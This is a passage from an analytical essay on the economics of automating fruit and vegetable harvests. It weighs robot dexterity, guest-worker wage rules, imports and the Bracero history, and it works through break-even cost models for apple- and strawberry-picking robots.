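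These results are strong evidence against the claim that robots cannot learn delicate tasks from cameras, but they don't show whether cameras can make a robot reliable. Holson cautioned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. He also did not know how a robot would find keys in a pocket, where a camera can't see. Still, he cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

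Touch sensors are improving as well. Columbia Magazine's *Robots Are Getting Touchy-Feely* reports that engineers at Columbia University built a robot with pressure sensors that can grasp eggs and grapes. According to Communications of the ACM, individual robot sensors and actuators can already surpass a human fingertip. Combining them all in one hand is difficult. People squeeze with around 70 newtons between two fingertips, while research hands manage a few dozen newtons per fingertip. In a standard clinical test, people place and remove 7-millimetre pegs within seconds, whereas many robot tests still use objects measured in centimetres.

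Durability may matter more to an employer than any of these. Steve Newman notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use. Tyler Habowski, a co-founder of the hand maker Kyber Labs, goes further in Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*: "There are literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work." Rivière and Denain describe a possible exception. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed.

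Hands are also expensive. 唐 (2026), in *具身还亏着，卖“手”的先赚翻了*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that they account for $8,650 to $10,380 of the cost of parts in Tesla's Optimus, about as much as Todd's entire mass-produced robot. Spread over Todd's 26,000 hours, $10,000 worth of hands would add only 38 cents an hour. If they wore out after 1,000 hours, they would add $10 an hour.

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (November 2026), Brooks compares today's learning methods to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for two centuries but was unsuitable for aeroplanes. He does not predict when current methods will stall. His comparison is a good reason not to assume that they will solve every problem, but it does not show that they will fail at this one.

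Delicate crops are the most likely to need skilled hands. In *A Tale of Two Valleys*, Summer Sullivan concludes from field visits, interviews and focus groups that the romaine lettuce harvest is highly unlikely to be fully automated, because the work takes so much skill, care and attention to detail. But partial automation can still greatly reduce the number of people a harvest employs.

Brooks himself expects manual jobs to change. He predicts that within 15 years there will be many specialised robots, some with wheels and some with suction cups instead of hands, and that people will call them all humanoids. Suction already works well on parcels, partly because shippers adopted soft packaging that the cups can grip. The Michigan apple robot has no fingers either, so the difficulty of building a robotic hand does little to protect pickers whose jobs it can do.

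## The case that wages, migration rules and imports decide

A grower whose labour costs are rising can buy a robot, but can also raise pay, bring in guest workers, buy equipment that speeds up hand picking, switch to a crop that needs less labour, or give up the market to imports. Many agricultural economists think the relative cost of these options, which depends partly on government policy, determines when growers mechanise a crop. On this view, few growers might buy a robot that picks well if guest workers cost less. American pickers might also lose their jobs to farms in Peru even if no grower buys a machine.

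*Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* (Calvin, Martin and Simnitt, 2022), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, sets out this view as a race between machines, guest workers and imports. Labour made up 38.5 percent of operating expenses on American fruit and nut farms in 2017, and real farm wages rose by 16 percent between 2000 and 2019, against 5 percent elsewhere. No one knows which option will win for a given crop, so some growers invest in all three.

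### The alternatives to a robot

Growers can raise pay to attract pickers, but competition from imports can stop them from passing the cost on to shoppers. Higher pay may also bring in less labour than growers expect. Calvin and colleagues cite research by Richards showing that some farm workers aim for a certain income and may work fewer hours when the hourly rate goes up.

Equipment can make human pickers faster. Apple pickers who use ladders spend up to a third of their time moving and positioning them, according to the case studies in Calvin, Martin and Simnitt's *Supplement to Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* (2022). A platform that carries pickers along the row removes that work. If it saved the full third, each picker could fill one and a half times as many bins, and the labour cost per bin would fall by a third, which would lower the cost a robot has to beat.

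Some pickers have resisted platforms, however. A platform crew fills shared bins and splits the piece rate, so the fastest pickers prefer to stay on ladders and keep their own earnings. In one survey, only one of 35 growers used platforms for the harvest, although platforms were common for pruning. H-2A workers have less say because they must accept the tasks their employer assigns.

Guest workers on H-2A visas cost more per hour than local workers, but possibly less for the same amount of picking. Calvin and colleagues give the example of a Washington State apple picker earning $16 an hour for 1,000 hours. Travel and housing bring the cost of an H-2A worker to $18.55 an hour. A local worker on the same wage costs $17.92, including payroll taxes that employers do not owe on H-2A wages. But payroll records from two labour contractors showed that H-2A workers, who were about ten years younger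 on average, picked 15 to 25 percent more per hour. Adjusted for this higher output, the cost of an H-2A worker falls to between $14.84 and $16.13 an hour.

H-2A workers also cannot leave mid-harvest for a better-paid job nearby, which gives the grower some of the security of owning a machine. Some employers pay them less than the rules require, so a robot on those farms has to compete with a wage below the legal minimum. Wallace cites a government report showing that the Labor Department found violations, most often over pay, in 84 percent of its investigations of H-2A employers between fiscal 2018 and 2023. The share among all employers may be lower, since investigators do not choose farms at random.

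Simnitt and Martin (2022), in *U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Industries Try To Cope With Rising Labor Costs*, report that some growers have cut production or moved to crops that need less labour, while larger firms have set up production overseas. Growers have cut back on crops including cantaloupe, iceberg lettuce, raisin grapes and field-grown fresh tomatoes, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

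### Losing the market to imports

Imports rose from 23 to 40 percent of the fresh fruit available in the United States between 2000–02 and 2017–19, and from 14 to 31 percent of the fresh vegetables. Calvin and colleagues give the shares by crop:

| Imports as a share of US supply | 2000–02 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Asparagus | 61% | 98% |
| Raspberries | 41% | 68% |
| Tomatoes | 32% | 61% |
| Strawberries | 6% | 18% |
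| Leaf and romaine lettuce | 1% | 10% |
| Apples | 8% | 5% |

Labour costs are only part of the reason the United States imports produce from Mexico. Mexico can grow produce in winter, when much of the United States is too cold, and shoppers want fresh fruit all year. Apples, however, keep well in storage, so American growers can supply them out of season. Imports can also help domestic growers. After the United States began to admit Mexican avocados, year-round supply made avocados more popular, and the American industry stayed profitable.

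Asparagus is a clearer case of labour costs driving production abroad. Workers have to cut the spears repeatedly over several months, as often as every day in warm weather, without harming the plant. Engineers tried and failed to build a machine that could do this. Between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, Mexican and Peruvian growers exported far more asparagus to the United States, and American output fell by 46 percent. American cutters became uneconomic to employ, and their work went to people in Mexico and Peru rather than to machines.

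Mexico's minimum wage in 2020 was equivalent to $5.80 a day, a tenth of what a worker on the US federal minimum would earn in eight hours. Most Mexican produce enters the United States without tariffs. A robot that costs less than pickers in California may therefore still be too expensive for growers there to compete with Mexican imports. Growers in Mexico could also buy the robot. Calvin and colleagues expect new farm technology to spread abroad quickly because some companies grow the same crops in both countries.

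Mexico's wage advantage could shrink. Birth rates there are falling, schooling is improving, people are leaving agriculture, and growers already report trouble finding workers. If Mexican farm wages rose, imports would cost more and growers in both countries would have more reason to invest in machines. Growers in Mexico have little reason to replace pickers at current wages. The H-2A visa programme draws on the same workforce, so American visa rules partly determine whether Mexican workers who pick fruit for American shoppers do so in Washington State or in Mexico.

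### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, American farms hired Mexican workers under the Bracero programme, a set of agreements between the two governments. The programme grew to supply almost half a million seasonal workers a year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay these workers, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on December 31, 1964, mainly to raise pay and create jobs for American farm workers.

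Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether the bracero programme had held down farm wages. They used government archives to calculate braceros' share of each state's seasonal farm labour in 1955. The share was above 20 percent in six states, including California and Texas, and lower or zero in the others. If so, farm pay should have risen fastest after 1964 in the states that had relied on the programme most.

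The size of the expected wage rise depends on how far farmers can adapt. Clemens and colleagues calculated that wages in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the workforce would rise by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing else, but by only about 3 percent if farmers could buy more equipment of the kind they already used. The estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data were precise enough to reject both predictions. The number of American seasonal workers in the affected states did not rise relative to other states either.

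Clemens and colleagues found little sign that unauthorised migrants took the braceros' place. Officials recorded that more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 returned to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

They think farmers instead changed how they produced their crops, or produced less. A simplified example shows why machines can keep wages from rising. According to Choices (2012), early tomato harvesters needed 2.9 hours of labour per ton, 60 percent less than hand harvesting, which implies about 7.25 hours by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine costs $5.20 a ton. Both methods then cost the same when the wage is about $1.20 an hour. If a labour shortage pushes the wage higher, more farmers switch to machines and need fewer pickers, which brings the wage back down. As long as some farms use each method, the wage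 stays near $1.20, even after many workers have left.

Where no suitable machine existed, farmers grew less. Clemens and colleagues tracked the output of nine important bracero crops. Output of tomatoes and cotton, which had mechanical harvesters, fell modestly and soon recovered. Output of sugar beets, which farmers could mechanise only in part, fell further and for longer. Five of the other six had large and lasting declines in output in the states that had lost the most workers.

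The evidence that wages did not rise is stronger than the evidence about why, which Clemens and colleagues call suggestive. Their clearest comparison is between California, where the use of tomato harvesters rose sharply as soon as the programme ended, and Ohio, which had not depended on braceros and had no such increase. This fits their explanation, but the two states may have differed in many other ways.

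### Why tomatoes could be mechanised

Researchers at the University of California, Davis began work on a tomato harvester in 1949, when braceros were plentiful. Commercial use began in the early 1960s, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). *Contradictory Impacts*, an article by The Henry Ford, an American history museum, reports that 25 machines picked about half a percent of California's crop in 1961. In 1965, the first harvest without braceros, 250 machines picked 20 percent. A year later, 512 machines picked 70 percent, so each machine was also picking a much larger share. By 1970, almost no one picked the crop by hand.

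The tomatoes were for paste, ketchup and other processed foods. The researchers changed the plant as well as the way it was harvested. A plant scientist bred tomatoes that ripened at about the same time, so one pass could gather most of the crop, and gave them a pear shape that could withstand the weight of other tomatoes piled on top. An engineer and a local manufacturer built a machine that cut the whole plant and shook the fruit loose. This killed the plant, but growers replant tomatoes every year anyway. Twelve workers rode on each early machine and removed green tomatoes and clods of dirt.

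Farmers and processors had to change their practices too. Farmers planted longer rows and left space for the machines to turn. Processors went from buying tomatoes in 50-pound boxes to buying them in 12.5-ton trailer loads. At the prices Calvin and colleagues use, a rejected box cost the farmer about $2, while a rejected trailer load would cost $1,000. California set up testing stations to judge quality independently, which stopped disputes from slowing the change.

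Fresh fruit is harder to harvest in one pass. An apple tree has to survive the harvest and bear fruit again next year, and its fruit may ripen over several weeks. Honeycrisp apples can need four or five rounds of picking, so a machine that took everything at once would pick many too early. Breeders can make some crops ripen more evenly, but they also have to preserve the taste and appearance that shoppers pay for. Replacing an orchard also takes much longer than sowing a new variety of tomato.

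Bruising also costs more in the fresh market. Between the 2017/18 and 2019/20 seasons, Washington apples sold for an average of $753 a ton fresh and $175 a ton for processing. If a machine bruised a tenth of a fresh crop so badly that it had to go for processing, the grower would lose about $58 for every ton harvested. For processing tomatoes at $80 a ton, throwing away a tenth of the crop would cost $8 for every ton harvested.

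Even when a machine can harvest wine grapes, their price can strongly affect whether using it saves money. Machines harvested almost all the wine grapes in California's San Joaquin Valley in 2020, for about $325 an acre. Some growers in Napa and Sonoma paid $1,500 to $2,000 an acre for hand picking. Napa grapes sold for an average of $5,769 a ton in 2019, so losing an extra 0.2 to 0.3 tons an acre would cancel the saving from the machine. At the $301 a ton that growers around Fresno received, the extra loss would have to be about 4 to 6 tons an acre. Vineyards in the valley are also larger, averaging more than 140 acres, compared with 36 on the North Coast, which makes it easier to keep a machine in regular use.

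### Who gained from the tomato harvester

*Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) gives the best-known estimate of the gains, a gross social return on research and development of around 1,000 percent before subtracting the losses of the workers whom the machines replaced. The return would still have been highly favourable if those workers had received compensation for their lost wages. The tomato pickers received none, and they had no organisation that could demand it.

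The effect on total farm employment is harder to establish. With labour per ton down 60 percent, output had to reach 2.5 times its earlier level to restore the original hours. California's output eventually quadrupled, from 3 million tons a year in the early 1960s to 12 million in 2019, but electronic colour sorters arrived in the 1970s and reduced the number of people needed on the machines. Canneries and other parts of the business needed more workers as output grew. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* therefore treats the overall effect on farm jobs as unknown. Even if total employment did not fall, pickers who lost their jobs did not necessarily find work in canneries.

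The machines were expensive and suited large farms, and the harvester soon displaced 80 percent of California's tomato growers as well, according to the Food & Environment Reporting Network (FERN). By one account FERN cites, the harvester also kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. If so, some of the pickers would have lost their work even without the machine.

The losses caused a political backlash. In the late 1970s the United Farm Workers union sued the University of California for using public money on research that benefited only the farmers who could adopt the harvester. The university kept its right to do such research, but had to add farmworker advocates to the boards that reviewed it. In 1979 the US agriculture secretary said his department would stop funding research that could replace "an adequate and willing workforce with machines". Governments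 can therefore influence mechanisation through research budgets as well as visas.

### Guest workers and wage rules today

American growers have so far responded to tighter labour supply largely by hiring guest workers. The number of H-2A guest worker positions approved by the government has risen every year since 2012, from about 85,000 to almost 400,000 in fiscal 2025. The American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate* reports more than 250,000 in the first half of fiscal 2026, which put the year on course for another record. In the past, only about 80 percent of approved positions led to a visa.

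Most of the growth in guest worker hiring came before the special minimum wage fell in October 2025, so the cut cannot be the main reason for it. Before then, the Labor Department set the minimum at the average earnings of farm workers in each state or region. That average included skilled staff and fast workers on piece rates, and employers complained that it pushed the minimum up every year. Growers still hired more guest workers, partly because many growers had no machine they could buy instead.

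The new method uses a survey of mostly non-farm employers and sets entry-level pay at roughly the 17th percentile. The department expected 92 percent of H-2A jobs to fall into that tier. Wallace reports that it estimated the change would move about $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers. That is about $6,200 for each position approved in fiscal 2025. A grower who kept 100 such workers would save around $620,000 a year, which lowers the price at which a robot would be worth buying.

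The August 2026 court ruling could reverse some of this. The judge found that the rates were "well below the relevant market wages" and that the U.S. Department of Labor had not properly considered the effect on American workers. Once new rates are issued, employers may have to make up the difference for work done since September 2, so growers who hired H-2A pickers this autumn cannot be sure what the harvest cost. The department says that no one owes back pay yet and that it will oppose any such obligation.

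This uncertainty can make growers delay buying a robot. One bought this winter might still be in use in 2031, and its value depends on minimum wages that the government cut in 2025 and now has to recalculate under a court order. Calvin and colleagues argue that growers with enough workers, even expensive ones, may wait until a machine has proved itself. Growers who fear having no workers at all may buy it as insurance against losing the crop.

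Immigration enforcement adds to that fear. Unauthorised immigrants made up 36 percent of crop workers outside the H-2A programme in a government survey covering fiscal 2016 to 2018. Removing them, or frightening them away from farms, makes labour scarcer and strengthens the case for machines. But Wallace reports that growers have responded to tighter enforcement, and to the shrinking domestic workforce, by using H-2A more. American growers lost their main guest-worker programme, Bracero, in 1965. H-2A has no cap on numbers, so stricter enforcement today should lead to less automation than that loss did.

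A House funding bill for fiscal 2027 would extend H-2A further, to year-round farm jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Using FY 2027 appropriations to build a deportation-to-guestworker pipeline*. Those jobs are otherwise good candidates for automation, because a machine would not stand idle between harvests.

| Change | Effect on hand labour | Incentive to automate |
|---|---|---|
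| New H-2A wage method, October 2025 | Cheaper, by $3.07 an hour in California | Weaker |
| Court ruling, August 2026 | Dearer if higher rates return | Stronger, but uncertain for now |
| Tighter immigration enforcement | Scarcer, unless growers hire through H-2A | Stronger, with H-2A absorbing part of the effect |
| Year-round H-2A jobs, if Congress approves them | More plentiful | Weaker |
| Higher wages in Mexico | Dearer there, which raises import prices | Stronger in both countries |

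Tariffs on imported produce would have a less certain effect. They would help American growers stay in business, which would preserve a market for harvesting robots. But they would also raise crop prices, so growers could better afford hand pickers and would lose more on every fruit a robot missed or bruised.

### When there is no machine to buy

However costly labour becomes, growers cannot buy a machine that engineers do not know how to build. Choices calls the existence of a technology on the market an obvious first step in replacing labour, and the Bracero evidence supports this. The end of the programme greatly increased sales of an existing tomato harvester, but for most of the other crops no comparable machine appeared in time to save their output.

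Asparagus growers faced high labour costs and cheap foreign competition for decades, but no selective harvester succeeded. Even generous funding may not be enough. Florida's citrus department spent about $10 million between 1997 and 2005 on machines that shake juice oranges from the trees. Late-season oranges had to be loosened with a chemical that regulators had not approved, and growers feared that shaking would harm trees already threatened by disease. By 2022, no one in Florida was using the machines.

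High labour costs can still speed up research, though the results may take many years. Apple growers in Washington State have funded a research commission since 1969. It published a technology plan in 2000 that led to the picking platforms, and it gave early funding to two companies developing apple-picking robots. Both companies later attracted private investors. The tomato harvester took more than a decade to reach farms. A wage rise today might therefore affect the machines available in the late 2030s more than those a grower can buy next year, unless AI speeds up development.

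A machine also needs enough buyers. Neill, in *Balancing Challenges of Scale and Scope Economies*, notes that 90 percent of American strawberry farms had eight acres or less in 2017. He estimates that a $50,000 robot working as fast as a person would break even if it replaced hand harvesting on 3.5 to 4.8 acres. He concludes that only about a tenth of farms are likely buyers, too few to bring the price down. But he compares the full price of the robot with a single year of labour costs, although a robot could work for several years. He also counts farms instead of acres, and contractors could take one robot from farm to farm, as they already do with raisin-grape harvesters. Small farms therefore probably hinder mechanisation less than he suggests.

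Wages and migration rules matter most when a machine works and costs about as much as hand picking, as the tomato harvester did in 1964. A modest change in pay can then determine whether a whole industry mechanises. If robots became as cheap and capable as Todd expects, wages and migration rules would matter much less. His estimate of 80 cents an hour for a robot is only slightly above Mexico's 2020 minimum wage, about 73 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. No plausible cut in the H-2A minimum wage would make an American picker competitive with such a robot.

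## What a harvesting robot must do to beat hand picking on cost

The tomato harvester spread across California once it cost about as much as hand picking. Two models estimate how far robots that pick fresh fruit are from that point. *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) calculates what an apple-picking robot would be worth to a grower in Washington State. *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology* (Delbridge, 2021) makes a similar calculation for strawberries in California. Both start from a typical farm budget, replace some of the pickers with a hypothetical robot, and compare profits per acre.

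### The money in an acre of apples

Charlton and colleagues use a 2019 budget for Gala apples. An acre yields 80 bins of 925 pounds each. A picker takes an hour and a half to fill a bin, so an acre needs 120 hours of picking, which costs $2,255 at $18.79 an hour including overhead. The packout rate, the share of apples sold fresh, is 80 percent. Fresh apples sell for $481 a bin, and processors pay $64.75 a bin for the rest.

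The robot has nine arms, each with a five-second cycle time. It picks 60 percent of the apples and people pick the rest. Its packout rate is 75 percent because it bruises more fruit than people do. One operator, paid 40 percent more than a picker, looks after two robots.

| Change when the robot replaces hand picking | Effect on profit per acre |
|---|---|
| Picking labour, including the operator | +$1,148 |
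| Revenue lost to extra damage | −$999 |
| Packing charges | +$388 |
| Fuel, lubrication and maintenance | −$405 |
| Overhead and interest on the lower running costs | +$116 |
| Total, before paying for the robot | +$248 |

People still spend 48 hours an acre picking what the robot leaves, and the operator's share adds about 8 hours, so picking labour falls from 120 hours to about 56. Checking and hauling the fruit takes another 64 hours with either method, so total harvest labour falls by about 35 percent.

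The robot picks 48 of the 80 bins. Because its packout rate is lower, 2.4 bins' worth of apples go to processors instead of the fresh market, at a loss of $416 a bin. The total loss is only 3 percent of the grower's revenue, but it cancels 87 percent of the saving on picking. The grower recovers some of this loss because the packing house boxes less fruit.

The budget may overstate the gain through its treatment of overhead and interest. It adds 5 percent for overhead to all running costs and then 5 percent for interest, so a dollar saved on picking counts as $1.10. But a grower's office costs might not fall when picking costs do. Without these two additions, the gain would be $132 an acre instead of $248.

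In this budget, growing Gala apples loses $10,721 an acre with hand picking and $10,473 with the robot. (One table in the paper gives the hand-picking loss as $10,277, but this is a misprint, since the revenue and costs beside it give the larger figure.) Charlton and colleagues say such losses are typical of perennial crops with high fixed costs. A grower who already has the trees would still lose $248 an acre less by using the robot.

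At 5 percent interest, a gain of $248 an acre each year for ten years is worth $1,952 an acre today. Charlton and colleagues assume that one robot covers 40.5 acres, which gives a break-even price of $79,046. No one sells such a robot yet, so its actual price is unknown. For a rough comparison, Delbridge assumes a price of $500,000 for a strawberry machine with 16 arms. At the same price per arm, nine arms would cost about $281,000.

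With a season of 90 ten-hour days and 15.6 hours of picking per acre, the robot should cover about 58 acres, not the 40.5 in the paper. It would cover 40.5 if it picked only 70 percent of the time. That is probably the missing assumption, because a later version of the model, which Gallardo (2025) presented to Washington farm employers in *Research on People and Machines*, includes 30 percent idle time. But the paper's costs include the operator only while the robot is picking. Paying the operator for the idle hours too would lower the break-even price to about $48,000. With no idle time and 58 acres, it would be about $123,000.

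### Why the break-even price is so sensitive

Hand picking costs about $28 a bin, and a bin of fresh apples sells for $481, so damage that lowers a bin's value by about 6% costs as much as picking it by hand. After operator and fuel costs, the robot saves the grower about $18.60 on each bin it picks, but the extra damage costs $11.90. The remaining $6.70 has to cover maintenance and the price of the machine.

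Each further percentage point of damage costs about $2.40 a bin. In the baseline, the robot's packout rate is 5 percentage points below that of hand picking. If the gap were 1 point, the break-even price would be $224,317. It would fall to zero at a gap of about 7.2 points. At 7.5 points it would be −$11,749, so a grower would lose money even if the machine were free.

Wages have a similarly large effect. If the hourly cost of labour rises by 25 percent, to $23.49, the break-even price rises by 127 percent, to $179,734. The saving on labour grows by 25 percent while the damage, packing and fuel costs stay the same, so nearly all of the extra saving is gain for the grower. By the same arithmetic, if labour cost less than about $15.10 an hour, the robot would not be worth using even if it were free.

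The break-even price also depends heavily on supervision. It falls to $7,190 with one operator per robot, rises to $103,002 with three robots per operator, and would be about $151,000 with no operator. AI that made the operator unnecessary would therefore be worth about $72,000 per robot to a grower who now has one operator for every two robots.

Charlton and colleagues assume that people pick the apples left by the robot as quickly as they would pick a full tree. This favours the robot, since leftover fruit usually takes longer to pick. If each leftover bin took 25 percent longer to fill, the gain from using the robot would disappear. If it took 50 percent longer, the grower would be about $249 an acre worse off than with hand picking, even before paying for the machine.

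Honeycrisp apples sell for more than Galas but bruise more easily. A grower earns $4,769 an acre picking them by hand and $4,416 with the robot, before paying for the robot, so its break-even price is negative, at about −$112,000. To justify a price of $150,000, the robot's packout rate would have to come within 1.7 percentage points of the rate for hand picking. As with Napa grapes, the grower loses more money on each damaged fruit because the fruit sells for more.

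### Newer numbers for apples

Gallardo's version of the model uses a 2024 budget and a labour cost of $23.75 an hour. The robot now has eight arms with a cycle time of four seconds, and it needs its own operator. Gallardo rounds its picking efficiency to 0.8 in the slides, but the yields listed there imply 75 percent. The robot picks 45 bins of fresh-market fruit an acre, which at a packout rate of 75 percent means it picks 60 of the 80 bins on each acre. The gain is $835 an acre over 53.9 acres, and on the earlier paper's financing terms that gives a break-even price of about $354,000 for the robot.

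The higher wage explains only part of the increase. Raising the wage to $23.75 in the original model, with nothing else changed, would give a break-even price of about $185,000. The average apple also now weighs 0.60 pounds instead of 0.44, so a bin holds 27 percent fewer apples. A robot that picks one apple at a time therefore fills the bin faster, while the time allowed for hand picking has barely changed. With the old apple weight, the gain would be about $480 an acre and the break-even price about $149,000, less than half the new price.

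Gallardo also considers a robot that sorts apples in the orchard, so that the grower doesn't pay the packing house to handle fruit that will be rejected. This raises the gain to as much as $2,339 an acre. But workers could also sort in the orchard, which would gain the grower $970 an acre without a robot, so the robot's advantage over that option is up to $1,369 an acre.

Tests of actual machines are less encouraging. Choices' *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting* reports that existing prototypes are not cost-effective for commercial use. Researchers in the Netherlands are testing an apple-picking robot made by Munckhof Fruit Tech Innovators. *Apple-picking robot evaluation* (NXTGEN Hightech, 2025) reports that its picking cost in 2024 was above the project's target of €2.00 a kilogram. *Evaluation Report* (Tummers, 2026) found that faster picking lowered the cost in 2025, but the robot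 was still more expensive than hand picking.

The target itself was far above the cost of hand picking. Wageningen University & Research's *Economische validatie en innovatieadoptie multifunctionele robot* puts the cost of picking pears by hand at 14 cents a kilogram, even with labour at €35 an hour. Apples may cost somewhat more or less to pick than pears, but not ten times as much.

Most of the difference between the models and the tests probably comes from the number of arms. Nine arms that each take five seconds to pick an apple together pick one every 0.6 seconds. NXTGEN Hightech's *Open Field Cultivation* reports that the Munckhof robot needs about 6.5 seconds an apple, and FreshFruitPortal's *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate* reports an average of four to five seconds for the two-armed Michigan robot. At 6.5 seconds each, a machine picking 200-gram apples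 handles about 111 kilograms an hour. Paying someone €35 an hour to watch it would cost 32 cents a kilogram, more than twice the cost of picking pears by hand, before counting the cost of the machine. Adding arms spreads that person's pay over more fruit, as long as the arms do not get in each other's way.

### A $500,000 strawberry harvester

Delbridge based his assumptions on interviews in early 2019 with executives at two companies developing strawberry robots, Harvest Croo Robotics and Agrobot. He assumed that a machine would cost $500,000, last ten years and need $50,000 of repairs a year. Operating it and packing the fruit would cost $50 an hour. With 16 arms that each pick a berry every ten seconds, it would fill 48 trays an hour. A worker fills three to eight, according to *Sample Costs to Produce and Harvest Strawberries* (Bolda, Tourte and colleagues, 2016), the University of California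 budget on which Delbridge built his model.

Excluding missed fruit, the machine costs $1.70 to $5.20 a tray, depending on its speed and picking efficiency. Hand picking at a piece rate of $1.90 costs about $2.70 a tray once employment costs are included. A robot at the low end of its range therefore fills a tray for less than a person does. But in Delbridge's main scenario, the robot passes through the field once and no one picks the berries it misses. Those berries would have sold for $10 a tray, so the loss can easily exceed the saving.

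The table gives Delbridge's estimates of net income per acre when each arm takes ten seconds a berry.

| Piece rate per tray | Hand picking | Robot picks 70% | Robot picks 80% | Robot picks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $3,992 | −$3,466 | −$706 | $2,053 |
| $2.30 | $14 | −$4,648 | −$2,258 | $131 |
| $2.70 | −$3,963 | −$5,830 | −$3,810 | −$1,791 |

The robot first beats hand picking at a piece rate of $2.30 if it picks 90 percent of the fruit, and at $2.70 if it picks 80 percent. At 70 percent, which Delbridge considered an optimistic estimate for the leading machines of 2019, it does not beat hand picking at any piece rate considered. Higher wages also hurt growers who use robots, because the machine cannot cover the whole field in the busiest months and human crews pick the rest.

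Speed can make up for some of the missed fruit. At seven seconds a berry, a robot that picks 90 percent of the fruit beats hand picking on cost even at $1.90, and one that picks 70 percent does so at $2.50 or more.

A grower could also send people in after the robot to pick the fruit it missed. Pickers fill trays more slowly when there is little fruit, so they would need a higher piece rate. Delbridge considered one and a half times and twice the usual rate. At one and a half times, the threshold at which the 90 percent robot starts to beat hand picking falls from $2.30 to $2.20, but at double pay it stays at $2.30.

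Other crops can require even higher success rates. Ting (2018) tested two kiwifruit harvesters in commercial orchards in New Zealand and found that, to break even, they had to successfully pick at least 95 percent of green kiwifruit and 97 percent of gold.

### What it means when both methods lose money

At a piece rate of $2.70, strawberry growers lose money with either method, but they lose $153 less per acre with the 80 percent robot than with hand picking. That is a weak reason to buy a $500,000 machine. Strawberry growers replant every year, unlike apple growers, whose orchards stand for years, so a grower who expects to lose nearly $4,000 an acre on strawberries can plant something else.

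If enough growers did that, strawberries would become scarcer and more expensive, which Delbridge's model leaves out. Higher prices would favour hand picking, as they would under a tariff. His figures imply that with the 80 percent robot, people still pick about 39 percent of the crop, and the robot misses a fifth of the rest, or about 850 trays an acre. With that much fruit lost, a price rise of only 20 cents a tray would make hand picking more profitable again.

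The $2.70 threshold is therefore a poor forecast of when growers would buy the robot. If pay rose to that level and strawberry prices did not, some growers would probably leave the business before they automated. If prices did rise, the robot would need to miss less fruit or pay would have to rise further. This problem affects the 90 percent robot less, because it misses only about 5 percent of the crop and is more than $2,000 an acre ahead of hand picking at $2.70.

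Hand picking now costs $4.80 a tray, according to *Sample Costs to Produce and Harvest Strawberries* (Bolda, Tourte and colleagues, 2024), compared with about $3.84 at the top piece rate in Delbridge's tables. The $4.80 figure is consistent with a wage of $16.50 an hour, 48 percent overhead and about five trays an hour.

Actual pay may be higher. The California Strawberry Commission's *Economic Impact Report* (2025) gives the minimum for field workers as $19.97 an hour in 2025, before piece-rate earnings. At that wage, with the same overhead and pace, a tray would cost about $5.80. But pay has not clearly risen since. An April 2026 advertisement for strawberry pickers in Oxnard, Crisalida Berry Farms' *Field Workers* (2026), offered $17 an hour, which would make a tray cost about $4.95.

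Other costs have risen too, so extending Delbridge's table would not give a reliable result. A rough update can use the 2024 budget's hand-picking cost of $4.80, strawberry price of $11 and interest rate of 8.25 percent, and raise the robot crew's pay by half, in line with field labour. If the machine still costs $500,000 and takes ten seconds a berry, the 80 percent robot leaves the grower about $1,400 an acre better off than hand picking, and the 70 percent robot about $600 worse off. Each extra $100,000 on the machine's price would cost the grower roughly $300 an acre a year.

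Higher pay has therefore lowered the picking efficiency a robot needs from about 90 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, assuming that it damages no more fruit than people do. Delbridge makes that assumption throughout, and the apple model shows how much can depend on it.

In the 2024 budget, growers who pick by hand also lose $13,694 an acre and would need about $12.65 a tray to break even. Yet Growing Produce's *Weather Wild Cards Keeping California Strawberry Growers on Their Toes* reports that California's strawberry acreage was due to grow by 5 percent in 2026, and that prices rose during the season from $7–10 a tray to $10–16. Many growers presumably have lower costs or better prices than the budget assumes. The loss in this sample budget therefore does not prove that the industry is about to shrink, but it does make the comparison with robots sensitive to the price of the fruit.

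### The cost of a short season

The apple robot works 900 hours a year, about a tenth of the total. Few growers have apples to pick for 90 days unless they grow several varieties that ripen one after another. The next table applies the model to seasons of other lengths, keeping maintenance at $2,700 a year and the robot's life at ten years.

| Picking season | Acres covered | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
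| 30 days, 10 hours a day | 13.5 | $11,000 |
| 45 days, 10 hours a day | 20.3 | $28,000 |
| 90 days, 10 hours a day | 40.5 | $79,000 |
| 90 days, 20 hours a day | 81 | $181,000 |

Cutting the season to a third of its length reduces the break-even price by 86 percent, because maintenance costs stay the same. If maintenance costs fell in proportion to use, the break-even price for a 30-day season would be about $26,000. A lightly used robot might also last longer than ten years, though a newer model could make it obsolete first.

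Fruit also has to be picked when it is ripe, so a grower may need many robots at once. Gallardo gives the example of picking 100 acres in three days, which takes 519 people working eight-hour shifts if they pick by hand. With robots, the presentation lists two machines and 65 people. Two machines could pick 100 acres over a 900-hour season, but not in three days. Each acre takes 16.7 robot-hours, so finishing in three 16-hour days would take about 35 machines. The 65 people would also have to work 16 hours a day. With eight-hour shifts, the grower would need about 130.

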